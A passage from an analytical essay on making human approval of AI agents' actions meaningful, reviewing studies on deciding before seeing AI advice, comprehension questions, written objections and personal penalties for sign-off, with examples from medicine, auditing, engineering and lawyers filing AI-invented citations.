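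Researchers have therefore tried asking people for their own decision first. This is one of several cognitive forcing functions, steps that interrupt a quick decision to make people think. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three of them with 199 online participants, who had to replace the most carbohydrate-rich ingredient in a photographed meal. A simulated AI system identified that ingredient correctly 75% of the time. Some participants chose before seeing its suggestion, some waited 30 seconds for it and some had to click to see it. For comparison, others saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately.

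When the AI was wrong, participants in the three forcing groups identified the right ingredient 27% of the time, compared with 8% for those who saw the suggestion immediately. The forcing groups followed the wrong suggestion 48% of the time, compared with 64% for the others. People who worked without AI identified the right ingredient 49% of the time on the same meals.

Across all the meals, however, forcing made no significant difference to accuracy (57% compared with 56%). This implies that the forcing groups did slightly worse when the AI was right, which would matter more at an approval step where the AI is nearly always right. The three forcing designs also did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment doesn't show that deciding first works better than the other two. Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex. People who liked and trusted the system more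 did worse on the meals that the AI got wrong.

More recent studies are mixed. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) randomly assigned 70 doctors to use a customized version of GPT-4 either from the start of a case or after giving their own answers. Doctors who answered first scored 82% and those who started with the AI scored 85%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI-first group did significantly better on the final diagnosis and next steps, by about 9 points. Answering first took 688 seconds per case, compared with 631 for starting with the AI. That difference was not significant, but it grew to 92 seconds and became significant when the researchers excluded six doctors who had not followed the instructions. Nearly all the doctors in both groups enjoyed using the tool.

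In this trial the AI alone scored at least as well as the doctors using it, so following its advice was usually sensible. The trial is therefore a weak test of whether deciding first helps people catch errors. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a less encouraging 373-participant study of psychiatric decisions about the risk of violence, in which three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations. The designs performed worst with people who don't much enjoy effortful thinking. *Who Does What?* cites research suggesting that forcing can even make people defer more to automation.

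Deciding first also doesn't stop people from changing their minds too readily. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts who had already made their own estimates moved about halfway toward the AI's estimate on average, and gave it more weight under time pressure. Moving halfway may be reasonable if the advice is good. But a principal who wants to know what an expert thought before seeing the AI's estimate has to keep the first answer as well as the final one.

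That first answer could be valuable as an attestation even if it doesn't improve the final decision. Everett and colleagues used the doctors' initial answers to measure their performance without the AI, which was 75%. A principal could do the same for overseers, provided they had no other AI system to consult. The principal should also hide the overseer's answer from the advising AI. The researchers told their AI to analyze each case independently, but its list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 48% of sampled cases when it could see them, compared with 3% when it couldn't.

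For many actions, it would take too long for overseers to decide what to do before seeing the agent's proposal. To decide how to archive inactive customers, for example, an overseer would have to do much of the agent's work. Predicting what the agent's script will do takes less effort and still requires reading the script. The overseer needs to see the script to make the prediction, but the system can hide the agent's explanation of it until the overseer has answered.

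### Comprehension questions in practice

A question is useful as an attestation only if some answers are wrong. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) gave 214 people AI-written plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained a planted error. Before giving their final verdict, some participants had to identify an assumption behind a step in the plan, some had to say what would happen if a key step changed, some did both and some did neither. These questions had no right or wrong answers.

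Participants who looked for assumptions accepted the flawed drafts least often, and those who answered the "what if" question accepted them most often. Neither group differed significantly from people who got no question. When the researchers adjusted for differences between participants and tasks, the assumptions question was associated with less accurate feedback than no question, which contradicts the raw ranking. The groups reported similar mental workload. Participants found the "what if" question more helpful, although it had the worse raw results, so asking overseers which questions they like is a poor way for a principal to choose them.

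Questions with right answers are common in research on programming. *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026) tested developers with four multiple-choice questions on each piece of code, including one that asked them to work out in their heads what the code would do. The code stayed visible, but participants had only two to three minutes and could no longer use the AI tool, so it was hard to skip the reading and look for the answers during the quiz. An approval gate could use a similar time limit, but slow, careful readers might then fail more often, which would lower s_R.

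*Mitigating "Epistemic Debt" in Generative AI-Scaffolded Novice Programming using Metacognitive Scripts* (2026) describes a check that is closer to a real gate. When a student inserts at least two lines or 50 characters of code at once, the software treats the code as AI-written and asks the student to explain why it works. A second AI model scores the explanation. A student who merely restates the code doesn't pass, and the model responds with guiding questions that don't give away the answer. Open questions are harder to answer by guessing than multiple-choice ones, but s_R and s_N now depend on how well the model grades.

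An overseer who passes a comprehension test may still miss a serious error. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) found that people who checked a detailed log of an AI agent's steps missed small errors with large effects. An overseer could correctly predict that the migration will archive customer C without considering whether it should. The principal can combine prediction questions with planted errors by putting errors in some migrations and comparing how often overseers answer the question correctly with how often they reject the migration.

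### When nobody can check the prediction

A rejected action never runs, so there is no outcome to compare with the overseer's prediction. If the principal scored only approved actions, overseers would have a reason to reject anything they found hard to predict. The scores would also leave out the actions that overseers considered most dangerous, where their judgment matters most.

Acting on predictions can also weaken the incentive to make good ones. *Optimal Information Acquisition Under Intervention* considers forecasters who predict an outcome that policymakers also control. If the policymakers always keep the outcome at the same level, a forecaster can predict that level without gathering any information. Similarly, if other safeguards stop nearly every harmful action, an overseer can predict that nothing harmful will happen with little risk of being wrong.

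Running the action on a copy solves much of this, because the system can score predictions about rejected actions as well as approved ones. *ReplayRCA* (2026) uses a related method to test AI supervisors. Each supervisor watches another AI agent in a simulated office and can replace one of its irreversible actions. Replaying the simulation shows what would have happened otherwise, so both needless interventions and missed mistakes count against the supervisor. However, a copy can't reproduce everything. For example, it can show which customers would get an email but not how many would complain.

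Some outcomes arrive too late to be useful. The shop might not learn that it archived the wrong customers until they complain months later, when other changes have made it hard to tell what caused the problem and the overseer may have left. Questions about immediate effects avoid the delay, but they test only whether the overseer understood what the script does, not whether running it was wise.

Questions also become predictable. If every question asks which customer will move, overseers will learn to find the line that selects customers and skip the rest. Colleagues can pass on tips, and overseers will be able to guess some answers from the title alone. The principal can monitor this by occasionally giving the same questions to people who haven't seen the script. Their success rate directly measures s_N, and a question they often answer correctly needs replacing.

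This test won't measure how often overseers get their answers from an AI assistant, which may be the most serious weakness. An examiner can take the assistant away for a three-minute quiz, but a developer at their own desk usually has another one open. A larger reward might not make them check its answer, either. In one experiment in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), access to AI advice reduced "I don't know" responses by 30 percentage points and accuracy by 17. Raising the stakes recovered only about 6 points of the lost accuracy and had no significant effect on how often people said they didn't know.

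## Written objections and reasons

Besides asking overseers for predictions that software can score against what an action did, a principal may want them to explain in their own words why the action is acceptable or what could go wrong with it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends requiring a documented reason when people agree with an AI system as well as when they disagree, and auditing a sample of the agreements for rubber-stamping. If only rejections need a reason, an overseer can save a few minutes by approving. But a written reason is evidence of review only if it is harder to write without reviewing the action.

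### Reasons, objections and conditions

The principal could ask for reasons to approve the action, the strongest objection to it, or a specific defect or condition that would change the decision. The action could again be the database migration that archives an online shop's inactive customers, but not those with store credit or a subscription.

Reasons for approving an action are the easiest to write without examining it, because the agent has usually supplied them already. If an agent proposes a migration to keep the customer list tidy, for example, the overseer only has to rephrase that reason.

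The agent's explanation is less help to someone who needs an objection. But most kinds of action have familiar risks, and an overseer who has read only the title, "Archive inactive customers", could write this:

> Archiving customer records could cause data loss. We should make sure there is a recent backup and that the relevant teams know about the change.

An overseer who has read the script and tried it on a copy of the database might write this instead:

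> The script checks only orders, so it will archive customers who still log in. On the copy, 312 of the 4,100 customers it archives logged in during the past month. I would approve it if it skipped anyone who has logged in this year.

The first objection would apply equally if the script archived the wrong customers or all of them. The second describes what this script does, gives a number anyone can reproduce with one query, and proposes a change that would resolve the objection.

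A specific defect is the hardest of the three to invent, but most good actions don't have a serious one. The principal can instead ask the overseer to name a condition under which they would reject the action, and to explain how they checked for it. For example, the overseer could write that they would reject the migration if it archived anyone with store credit, and that they checked the 4,100 customers on the copy and found none who had any.

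The pass rates in this table are invented, but they show how much the choice could matter. A review costs $9 of the overseer's time and doesn't change the cost of writing the text.

| What the overseer must write | Pass rate after a review | Pass rate without one | Smallest B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons for approving | 0.95 | 0.85 | $90 |
| The strongest objection | 0.90 | 0.60 | $30 |
| A condition that the principal checks | 0.90 | 0.15 | $12 |

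The table assumes that the overseer has no AI assistant that can read the script for them.

### Code approved without comment

Code reviewers often approve changes without commenting. *Towards unmasking LGTM smells in code reviews* (2024) examined pull requests from five large software projects and found that 64.7% had reviews without any comments. "LGTM" is short for "looks good to me", and an LGTM smell is a sign that a review was superficial. When the researchers inspected reviews by hand, they found this smell 3.5 times as often in comment-free reviews as in commented ones. Comment-free pull requests also had more late commits, changes that developers make after the reviewer has approved.

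In *The Merge Is the Signature*, Voss cites these results from the ICSME 2024 software conference to argue that an approval doesn't establish that anyone understood the code. The essay leaves out a fourth result, the study's closest measure of harm. The problems that the pull requests were meant to fix did not reopen significantly more often after reviews without comments. Many of those changes may have needed no comment. The researchers also had to judge from written records whether a review was superficial, so they may have treated a lack of comments as a sign that it was.

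A missing comment is therefore only weak evidence of ratification. If the principal required comments, even that evidence would disappear, because reviewers with nothing to say would write something anyway.

### Reasons for overriding hospital alerts

Hospital software shows how people respond when a system asks them for a reason many times a day. When a clinician orders a drug that may be unsafe for the patient, the software displays an alert. The clinician can override it and either select a reason from a menu or type one. Overriding an alert is much like approving a risky action at an approval gate.

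*Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* covers about 4.2 million overridden alerts at two hospitals in Saudi Arabia. Staff selected no reason for 37.7% of them. For another 43.3% they chose "physician approved override", which adds little beyond the fact of the override. They typed a reason in fewer than 0.5% of cases, and 68% of the 13,461 typed entries were nonsense, such as "S", "CCCC" or "Gjgfh".

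Since the software accepted "CCCC", someone who had ignored the alert could override it as easily as someone who had considered it carefully. Most of the overrides may still have been right, because many alerts concern minor risks. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* reports a review of overrides of 496 drug interaction alerts in primary care. Reviewers judged 158 of the overrides (32%) inappropriate because the combination put the patient at risk, for example of a sharp fall in blood pressure, or made a drug less effective. The most common reason clinicians gave was "will monitor as recommended" (43.9%). They chose "other" for 19.7% of overrides but typed an explanation for only 3.6%.

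If a clinician promises to monitor the patient, a hospital could at least check later whether that happened. By choosing some other menu reasons, the clinician comes close to admitting that no review has taken place. In *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, clinicians received 1,243 alerts about high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease and overrode 59.6% of them. For 15.1% of all the alerts, the reason was "will review chart", which suggests that the clinician had not finished reviewing the chart.

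The 98 comments that clinicians typed in that study were more informative than the menu choices. Clinicians used some to disagree with the recommendation and some to report that the patient could not tolerate the recommended drug. A colleague could check the patient's record for the intolerance, and someone who didn't know the patient would be unlikely to think of it.

### Reasons that leave out the AI

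Even thoughtful reasons may not reveal how much an overseer relied on AI. Anthropic tested this directly with causal-inference practitioners, who spent about an hour evaluating an advisory program for a fictional farming cooperative. They had to choose, for example, whether to measure crop yield per hectare or yield relative to operating costs (Turner, 2026, *AI advice and expert judgment*). A coin flip assigned an option to each participant's agent, which made the best honest case for it, and participants usually adopted that option.

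Herdağdelen and colleagues report that participants accurately recalled most of their decisions afterward, but few mentioned the agent when explaining them. The agent also influenced participants' final recommendations to expand or end the program. In an exploratory analysis, the agent's assigned preferences on the analytical choices alone predicted 82% of these recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one.

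The experiment does not show that participants were hiding anything. Both options were defensible, so following the agent was not a mistake, and someone justifying a choice may naturally give the argument for it without saying who made the argument first. The study had only 50 participants, and KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) notes that the researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 had started. But the effect on the analytical choices was so large that neither point casts much doubt on it.

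Asking overseers whether the AI influenced them may not help. The Transmitter describes an experiment in which researchers gave real estate agents and students property listings with manipulated prices. The listed price affected both groups' judgments equally. The students admitted this, while the agents largely denied it and said they had relied on the property, the neighborhood and their professional judgment.

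### Cover letters after ChatGPT

Generative AI can now write a plausible reason or objection in seconds, so reviewers need a much larger reward to make reviewing worthwhile. The best evidence on how this affects written signals comes from job applications.

Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied about 61,000 coding jobs on Freelancer.com, an online marketplace for short-term work, between 2021 and mid-2024. The jobs attracted 2.7 million applications, each with a price and a short written proposal. The researchers used an AI model to score how closely each proposal engaged with the job posting. They gave half as much weight to general qualities such as clear English, and no credit for tailoring if a proposal was nearly identical to another by the same worker. They measured effort as the time between a worker's first click on the posting and their application.

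Before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, job proposals worked much like education in Spence's model. Proposals that took longer to write were more tailored, even when the researchers compared applications by the same person. Effort also predicted whether a hired worker would complete the job successfully. A proposal that was one standard deviation more tailored improved the worker's chances of being hired as much as lowering the price by $25.67. General writing quality and relevant skills had no clear effect of their own.

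For jobs posted after late March 2024, the equivalent price cut was only $14.85. Among proposals written with the site's own AI tool, those that took longer were less tailored, perhaps because workers who submitted the AI's draft unchanged finished fastest. A tailored proposal also no longer predicted that a hired worker would complete the job.

Galdin and Silbert also simulated a market in which proposals carry no information. In the simulation, employers hired workers in the top fifth of ability 19% less often and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often. The simulation uses data from before ChatGPT, so these figures are estimates of the effect of losing the signal, not changes observed on the site.

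*Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) uses more than 5 million cover letters to study the launch of the same AI tool in April 2023. After the launch, the correlation between tailoring and callbacks (private conversations that employers start with applicants) fell by 52%. It also fell for letters written without the tool, because employers could not tell which letters had been written with it. The correlation between callbacks and workers' reputation scores, which are based on past work on the site, rose by 22%. OpenAI had released GPT-4 a month earlier, so the tool may not be responsible for the whole change. The researchers found no change in overall hiring or job completion, but they call this result preliminary.

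Careful overseers would face the same problem as workers who wrote their own letters. Once principals learn that an AI assistant can produce a good objection, they will discount good objections from everyone. Banning AI-written text would be hard to enforce. For example, Freelancer.com could see which workers had clicked on its own tool but not which had pasted in text from another.

Scientific journals already face this problem with peer review, in which researchers write objections to each other's papers. *Peer review in the age of machines* cites a survey of more than 1,600 researchers, over half of whom had used AI tools when reviewing, often despite publishers' rules against uploading unpublished work. The publisher Frontiers has responded by giving its reviewers its own AI platform.

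### A model of readers with too much to read

Employers on Freelancer.com responded to cheaper writing by relying more on reputation. Kuhle (2026), in *AI-Augmented Research*, models where this could lead. Readers with limited time receive research papers from authors of varying reputation, and can ignore each paper, check it or trust it. Let ρ be the chance that an author's paper is correct, V the value of using a correct paper, D the damage from using an incorrect one, and c the cost of checking. Ignoring a paper is worth nothing. The other two choices are worth

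checking: ρV − c

trusting: ρV − (1 − ρ)D.

Checking is therefore better than ignoring when ρV is greater than c, and better than trusting when (1 − ρ)D is greater than c. Suppose V is 1, D is 2 and c is 0.2. Readers then check papers by authors whose reputation is between 0.2 and 0.9. They ignore everyone below that range and trust everyone above it.

As writing takes less effort, more papers compete for the same reading time, so readers give up more by checking one. If this loss rises to 0.5, they check only authors with reputations between 0.5 and 0.75. When the loss reaches two-thirds, the range disappears, and readers trust everyone with a reputation above two-thirds and ignore the rest. As the effort of writing approaches zero, so does the share of papers that anyone checks.

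A principal who receives hundreds of written objections a week is in a similar position. They might stop reading what their most trusted overseers write, which would give those overseers less reason to keep reviewing. Kuhle's model leaves out this last effect because authors' reputations are fixed in it.

Conversely, readers in the model check a wider range of authors if AI reduces the effort of checking faster than the effort of writing. A principal should therefore ask for text that is easy to check, even if it no longer takes much effort to write.

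### What reviewers of AI-written code look for

Software projects have had to decide which kinds of text they still trust. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 practitioners from 31 countries about pull requests written largely by AI. Here the person submitting the code, rather than the one approving it, has to prove that they did the work, but the reviewer faces the same problem a principal does.

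The most common reason to postpone or skip a review, selected by 64.9% of respondents, was a vague or generic AI-written description. When respondents rated what makes a newcomer's AI-written code credible, a professional response to initial feedback came first, with 82.4% rating it highly or extremely influential, just ahead of testing evidence that goes beyond "it works for me". Only 23.4% gave an active GitHub profile that rating. For newcomers suspected of submitting AI output without much thought, the most popular remedy was to make them demonstrate understanding before the review.

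The researchers suggest that AI has made fluent descriptions easy to produce, while responding well to feedback still requires understanding the change. They acknowledge that they formed this interpretation after seeing the results. They ran the survey only once, so it can't show that descriptions used to carry more weight or responses less. AI agents can also answer feedback politely, so a good response is stronger evidence when it explains something specific about the code.

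Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Is Not Enough*, report further answers from what appears to be the same survey. For AI-written code, 55.2% of respondents counted reasoning through the critical cases themselves as sufficient evidence to approve, compared with 28.5% for human-written code. Reasoning through the cases oneself is a sensible response to unreliable text, but a principal who did it for every approval would no longer need an overseer.

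### Assigned critics and authentic dissent

An organization can make sure someone objects to a proposal by appointing a devil's advocate, whose job is to argue against it whatever they think of it. An authentic dissenter, by contrast, objects because they believe something is wrong.

Suppose 1% of actions are bad, and an overseer who is free to stay silent objects to 80% of the bad ones and 2% of the good ones. By Bayes' rule, an objection raises the chance that the action is bad from 1% to about 29%, before anyone reads it. A devil's advocate objects to every action, so an objection alone leaves the chance at 1%, and the principal has to judge the argument on its merits.

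Appointing a critic still has advantages. People may resent an overseer who delays their work, but they are less likely to if the overseer's role requires it. Assigned arguments can also be persuasive. Anthropic's agent was in effect an assigned advocate, and it persuaded most of the experts, but they didn't know that its position was random and might have discounted its arguments if they had.

Using an AI model to write objections now costs very little money, so the principal could have a model write the obvious objections to each action, then ask the overseer to show with evidence why the most serious one doesn't apply. The overseer would get no credit for repeating the model's objections.

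### Why objection quotas produce boilerplate

A rule that every approval must include an objection makes every overseer a devil's advocate. If 10 actions in 1,000 are bad, at least 990 of the objections will concern good actions. Overseers will soon find a few sentences that are always accepted, such as a reminder to check the backup. Careful overseers will use them too, because they often have nothing to object to, so their objections will look the same as those of careless overseers.

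The quota also wastes the principal's attention. Reading 1,000 objections at a minute each takes nearly 17 hours. If the overseer in the earlier example objects only when they see a problem, the principal has about 28 objections to read, 8 of which concern bad actions.

When objections are voluntary, a careful overseer with no concerns and one who never looked both stay silent. To tell them apart, the principal can accept "no objection" as an answer but still require the overseer to state a condition and how they checked it.

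### Checks, follow-up questions and a record of changes

The principal can verify the objection about the 312 customers by running the same query, and software could do this automatically. To find out how easily someone could fake such objections, the principal can ask a few people to write some after seeing only the titles of actions. The principal can then mix these with real objections and have a colleague grade them all.

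An AI assistant with access to the script could still write a true and specific objection, which would then be weak evidence that the overseer had looked at the script. But the principal would have learned that the script archives people who log in. A true objection improves the decision no matter who wrote it, which is a good reason to ask for objections instead of reasons for approving.

Live follow-up questions can provide better evidence about the overseer. The principal might ask why logins matter for this script, or which customers the proposed change would spare. Suppose an AI assistant writes everyone's text for free and all of it passes, so that the text alone can't make reviewing worthwhile at any reward. The principal follows up on a random share f of approvals. Overseers who did the review answer well 95% of the time, and those who didn't do so 20% of the time. With a $9 review,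 the engagement condition becomes

0.75 × f × B ≥ $9,

so B must be at least $12/f. That is $120 if the principal follows up on one approval in ten, $24 for every second approval, and $12 for all of them. At five minutes each, following up on a tenth of 200 approvals takes the principal 100 minutes. The questions should come soon after the approval, because a careful overseer may have forgotten the details a week later. In a chat window, the overseer could pass the questions to the assistant, so a short call is safer.

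At an approval gate, the principal can also record each objection, the agent's answer and any resulting change to the action. *An Empirical Study of Overlooked Code Review Comments* found that about 7.5% of pull requests in 80 open-source projects had at least one review comment that developers ignored. These pull requests took longer and were less likely to be accepted.

Such a record is easy to inflate if every change counts. An agent will usually rename a variable as soon as someone asks, so an overseer could build an impressive record from trivial requests. For the migration, the principal should count only changes that affect which customers the script archives. Objections that the agent refutes with good evidence should not count against the overseer, or overseers will raise only the objections they are sure of.

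An overseer whose objections never change anything may be writing boilerplate or supervising a very good agent. Planted errors can help the principal tell which, because a careful overseer should be able to say what is wrong with them.

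## Sign-off that puts the overseer's money, licence or job at risk

An overseer can answer a question correctly or write a convincing objection and still lose nothing if the action later does damage. The principal can change this by making the overseer stake money, a licence, a job or their reputation on the approval being right. Auditors, engineers and lawyers already sign documents on similar terms.

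Signing is as quick as clicking a button, so a signature is evidence of review only because of what may happen to the overseer afterward. The overseer's expected loss must be higher for signing without checking than for signing after checking, by at least enough to offset the time and effort of checking.

### How large the penalty has to be

Let L be the penalty, and let t be the chance that the principal traces a failure to the person who approved the action. Suppose every bad action that gets through causes a failure. An overseer who approves everything unread can expect to lose ptL per action. One who reviews misses only a share 1 − q of the bad actions, and so can expect to lose p(1 − q)tL. Reviewing is worthwhile when the difference covers its cost:

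pqtL ≥ r.

This is the engagement condition with L in place of B. The pass rates differ by pqt, and the effort of attesting cancels out because signing takes everyone a second.

If one action in 1,000 is bad, a review catches 80% of bad actions and the principal traces half of all failures, then reviewing lowers the overseer's chance of a penalty by 0.0004. If a review costs $10, the penalty must be at least $25,000 for reviewing to be worthwhile to the overseer.

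Like the reward for correct decisions, the required penalty grows as the AI system improves. It costs the principal far less, though, because the overseer pays it only after a failure.

### Large penalties or likely ones

Gary Becker (1968), in *Crime and punishment*, analyzed how a government should choose between spending more on catching offenders and punishing them more heavily. To a first approximation, people respond to the chance of punishment multiplied by its size, so a one-in-ten chance of a $1,000 fine deters about as much as a guaranteed $100 fine. Whoever designs an approval gate faces the same trade-off between catching more bad sign-offs and penalizing them more heavily.

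| AI error rate (p) | Chance of tracing a failure (t) | Smallest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.5 | $2,500 |
| 0.001 | 1 | $12,500 |
| 0.001 | 0.5 | $25,000 |
| 0.001 | 0.1 | $125,000 |
| 0.0001 | 0.5 | $250,000 |

Announcing a bigger penalty costs far less than investigating failures, so a principal may be tempted to investigate little and threaten a lot. This works only if overseers take a tiny chance of being penalised seriously, and someone who has never met a penalised colleague may treat that chance as zero. Better investigations also show the principal what went wrong. Signed digital receipts establish who approved what, but someone still has to work out which action caused the failure.

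Large penalties also fall on careful people. At 40 approvals a day, an overseer who reviews every action in the example would lose $25,000 about once a year (250 working days). An overseer who never reviews them would lose it about once every 50 working days. If half of all approvals follow a review, about one penalty in six will fall on someone who reviewed the action.

The principal can instead punish only those who turn out not to have reviewed the action. If investigators could always tell who had reviewed it, the smallest penalty would fall to $20,000 and careful overseers would not be punished. Judging one action after a failure is easier than watching every approval, since investigators can question the overseer and study the overseer's notes from the time. But an error often looks obvious once people know what it caused, so investigators may blame someone who checked carefully and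 missed it.

### Refusing everything unread

With a $25,000 penalty, approving an action unread costs the overseer an expected $12.50. Reviewing it first also costs $12.50, made up of $10 for the review and $2.50 in expected penalties for the errors it misses. The overseer can also refuse the action without reading it. If refusing costs them the equivalent of $5, perhaps in complaints from colleagues, they do best by refusing everything.

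A larger penalty doesn't solve this, because it also makes approving after a review riskier.

| Penalty | Approve unread | Review, then decide | A refusal must cost at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | $5 | $11 | Reviewing never pays |
| $25,000 | $12.50 | $12.50 | $12.50 |
| $50,000 | $25 | $15 | $15 |
| $100,000 | $50 | $20 | $20 |

An overseer who refuses everything blocks every bad action, but also blocks 999 good ones for each bad one. Their refusals are no more informative than approvals from an overseer who doesn't read what they approve.

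Wrongful refusals must therefore carry a cost too. In the example, the principal has to add $7.50 to the $5 that a refusal already costs the overseer. The principal could have someone re-examine one refusal in five and charge the overseer $37.50 whenever the action turns out to have been good. The principal could instead pay overseers $7.50 for each correct decision, which has the same effect and helps compensate careful overseers for their risk.

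Neither version should frighten an overseer into approving an action they seriously doubt. If they think an action has a 10% chance of being bad, approving it costs them $1,250 in expectation, while refusing it costs about $12. A principal who sets a much higher charge to reduce refusals could frighten overseers into approving such actions.

### Audit partners who sign their own names

When an accounting firm audits a company, one of the firm's partners leads the work. British audit reports used to carry only the firm's name. In the late 2000s, the UK began requiring the lead partner to sign personally, which made it easier for investors and future clients to connect a bad audit with the partner who led it.

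Carcello and Li (2013), in *Costs and Benefits of Requiring an Engagement Partner Signature*, compared British companies' accounts in the year before the signature requirement with those in the year after. They also used similar American companies and companies elsewhere in Europe as comparisons. After the requirement took effect, British companies had smaller abnormal accruals, which are accounting adjustments to profit that a company's circumstances don't explain. Companies were less likely to narrowly meet an earnings target, a common sign of manipulated figures, and reported earnings became more informative to investors. Auditors more often issued qualified reports, in which they state reservations about the accounts, and audit fees rose significantly.

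The higher fees are consistent with partners checking more, though they may also include payment for the added personal risk. The qualified reports, which are the auditor's equivalent of a refusal, are harder to interpret because some may reflect problems that partners would previously have missed and others may be defensive. The accounts also improved, which suggests that partners did more than protect themselves.

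The change also came during the financial crisis, when auditors everywhere had reasons to be careful. The foreign comparisons help separate the effect of the rule from that of the crisis, but they can't rule out that the crisis affected British auditors differently. Liu (2017), in *Does the Requirement of an Engagement Partner Signature Improve Financial Analysts' Information*, found that analysts had better information about British companies after the rule, partly because audits had improved. This supports Carcello and Li's finding, but it concerns the same British change.

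The US audit regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, has required audit firms to disclose the lead partner's name since 2017, but doesn't require the partner to sign the report personally. According to *Impact of the disclosure of audit engagement partners on audit quality*, the board expected disclosure to make auditors more accountable and eventually to improve audits, but earlier research on other countries had mixed findings. Naming partners should matter less where regulators and employers can already trace a bad audit to the person responsible.

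### Executives and engineers

After accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, the US Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, which requires a public company's chief executive and chief financial officer to certify its financial reports. An executive who certifies a report knowing that it breaks the rules can face a fine of up to $1 million and up to 10 years in prison. The limits rise to $5 million and 20 years for willful violations.

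These penalties are enormous, but they depend on what the executive knew. An executive who signs a false report without reading it doesn't know it is false, and neither does one who reads it carefully and misses the problem. If both escape punishment, the penalty gives them no reason to read. In 2005, a jury acquitted the former head of HealthSouth, the first chief executive tried under the Act. His lawyers had argued that subordinates hid a huge fraud from him.

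Another part of the Act partly closes this gap by requiring executives to certify that they have reviewed the report and that they maintain controls designed to bring important information to them. At an approval gate, the principal could similarly penalise an overseer for falsely stating that they reviewed an action, instead of for knowingly approving a bad one. The effect of the executives' signatures is hard to isolate because the same law also changed the rules for auditors, boards and internal controls.

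American engineers risk their licenses when they put their seal on a design. In 1981, two suspended walkways collapsed at the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City, killing 114 people. The engineering firm had approved drawings in which the steel fabricator changed how the walkways hung from the ceiling, doubling the load on a critical connection. Missouri later revoked the licenses of two of the firm's engineers. Approved drawings make it relatively easy to trace such a failure. The case shows that an engineer can lose a license for an inadequate check, but it doesn't show how much this threat improves how well engineers check other designs.

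### Lawyers who sign invented citations

*Rule 11 Signature Requirement* (Richmond, 2025) describes the US federal rule that someone must sign every document filed in a civil case. The signer certifies that they have made a reasonable inquiry into the facts and the law. AI models sometimes invent court decisions, so a lawyer who files an AI-drafted brief is an overseer, and the court relies on their signature.

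In January 2025, three lawyers in a case against Walmart signed a filing that cited nine decisions, eight of which did not exist. One of them had asked his firm's AI tool to add case law. The other two had not seen the document before it went to the court under their names. The U.S. District Court for the District of Wyoming's *Order on Sanctions and Other Disciplinary Action* (2025) held that all three had broken the rule on signed filings, because a signer can't delegate the duty to check. The court did not need to find bad faith. It noted that the fake citations lacked page references and full dates, so they looked wrong even to someone who didn't look them up. The drafter received the heaviest sanction, which included losing his permission to appear in the case.

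The other side pointed out the problem within a week, and the court ruled 33 days after the filing. Few failures at an approval gate would be as easy to trace. In theory, this gives lawyers a strong reason to check, but many still don't.

Damien Charlotin keeps a public database of court decisions worldwide that deal with AI-invented material. It listed 2,334 cases on November 23, 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). Vaquill (2026), a legal data company, found that 1,492 of the 2,184 cases listed in October were American, and that 587 of those involved lawyers. Most of the rest involved people representing themselves. The American cases involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024 and 207 in 2025, and had already reached 361 in 2026.

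Rodriguez (2026), in *Harboring No Hallucinations*, concludes that sanctions have failed to deter lawyers. The growing count of briefs with fakes doesn't establish this, because nobody knows how many briefs lawyers drafted with AI. If 100 of 10,000 such briefs contain fakes one year and 400 of 100,000 do the next, the count quadruples while the rate falls from 1% to 0.4%. AI use has spread, and Rodriguez cites a 2025 survey in which 54% of lawyers at private firms used generative AI for some of their work. The count also leaves out fakes that nobody noticed, which Charlotin says the database does not track.

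The number of new cases worldwide has started to fall, from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, though the latest totals may rise as Charlotin finds more decisions. Charlotin told Robert that the main reason for the fall was better AI models and tools. If so, p has fallen and lawyers may be checking no more than before. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, found no steady improvement across eight generations of ChatGPT models. The best model from mid-2024 invented or mismatched 1.23% of its citations, compared with 6.57% for GPT-5.1. But GPT-5.1 dates from late 2025, and models may have improved since then.

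Penalties are uncertain and usually not large. Among the 587 cases involving American lawyers, Vaquill counted 116 with a professional sanction and 158 with a payment above a dollar, so more than half had neither. The median payment was $3,000. *Confronting the Hard Numbers Behind Lawyers, AI, and Phantom Precedents* (Langham, 2026), whose figures include people without lawyers, reports that courts imposed monetary sanctions in 97 of 524 American cases from 2025 and 58 of 668 from the first seven months of 2026. Langham describes an ongoing crackdown, although the share of cases with monetary sanctions fell. Some of the newer cases were probably still open.

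A rough calculation suggests why such fines may not be enough. Suppose a brief has 20 AI-written citations, each with an independent 1.23% chance of being fake. About 22% of such briefs would contain at least one fake. Suppose also that an hour of checking, which the lawyer values at $300, would catch every fake. Even if courts noticed every bad brief, a $3,000 fine in 27% of cases (158 of 587) would average only about $180 per unchecked brief, less than the $300 for checking. The threat of suspension, lost clients and embarrassment has to make up the difference.

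Some courts also make lawyers pay the other side's costs. Rodriguez describes awards of $23,495.90 and $85,567.75, compared with ordinary penalties of $250 to $7,500 on individual lawyers. He proposes letting courts order such payments on their own initiative. He would also end the 21-day period in which lawyers who cite fake law can avoid an opponent's request for sanctions by withdrawing the filing. In the engagement condition, the first change would raise L and the second would raise the chance of having to pay it.

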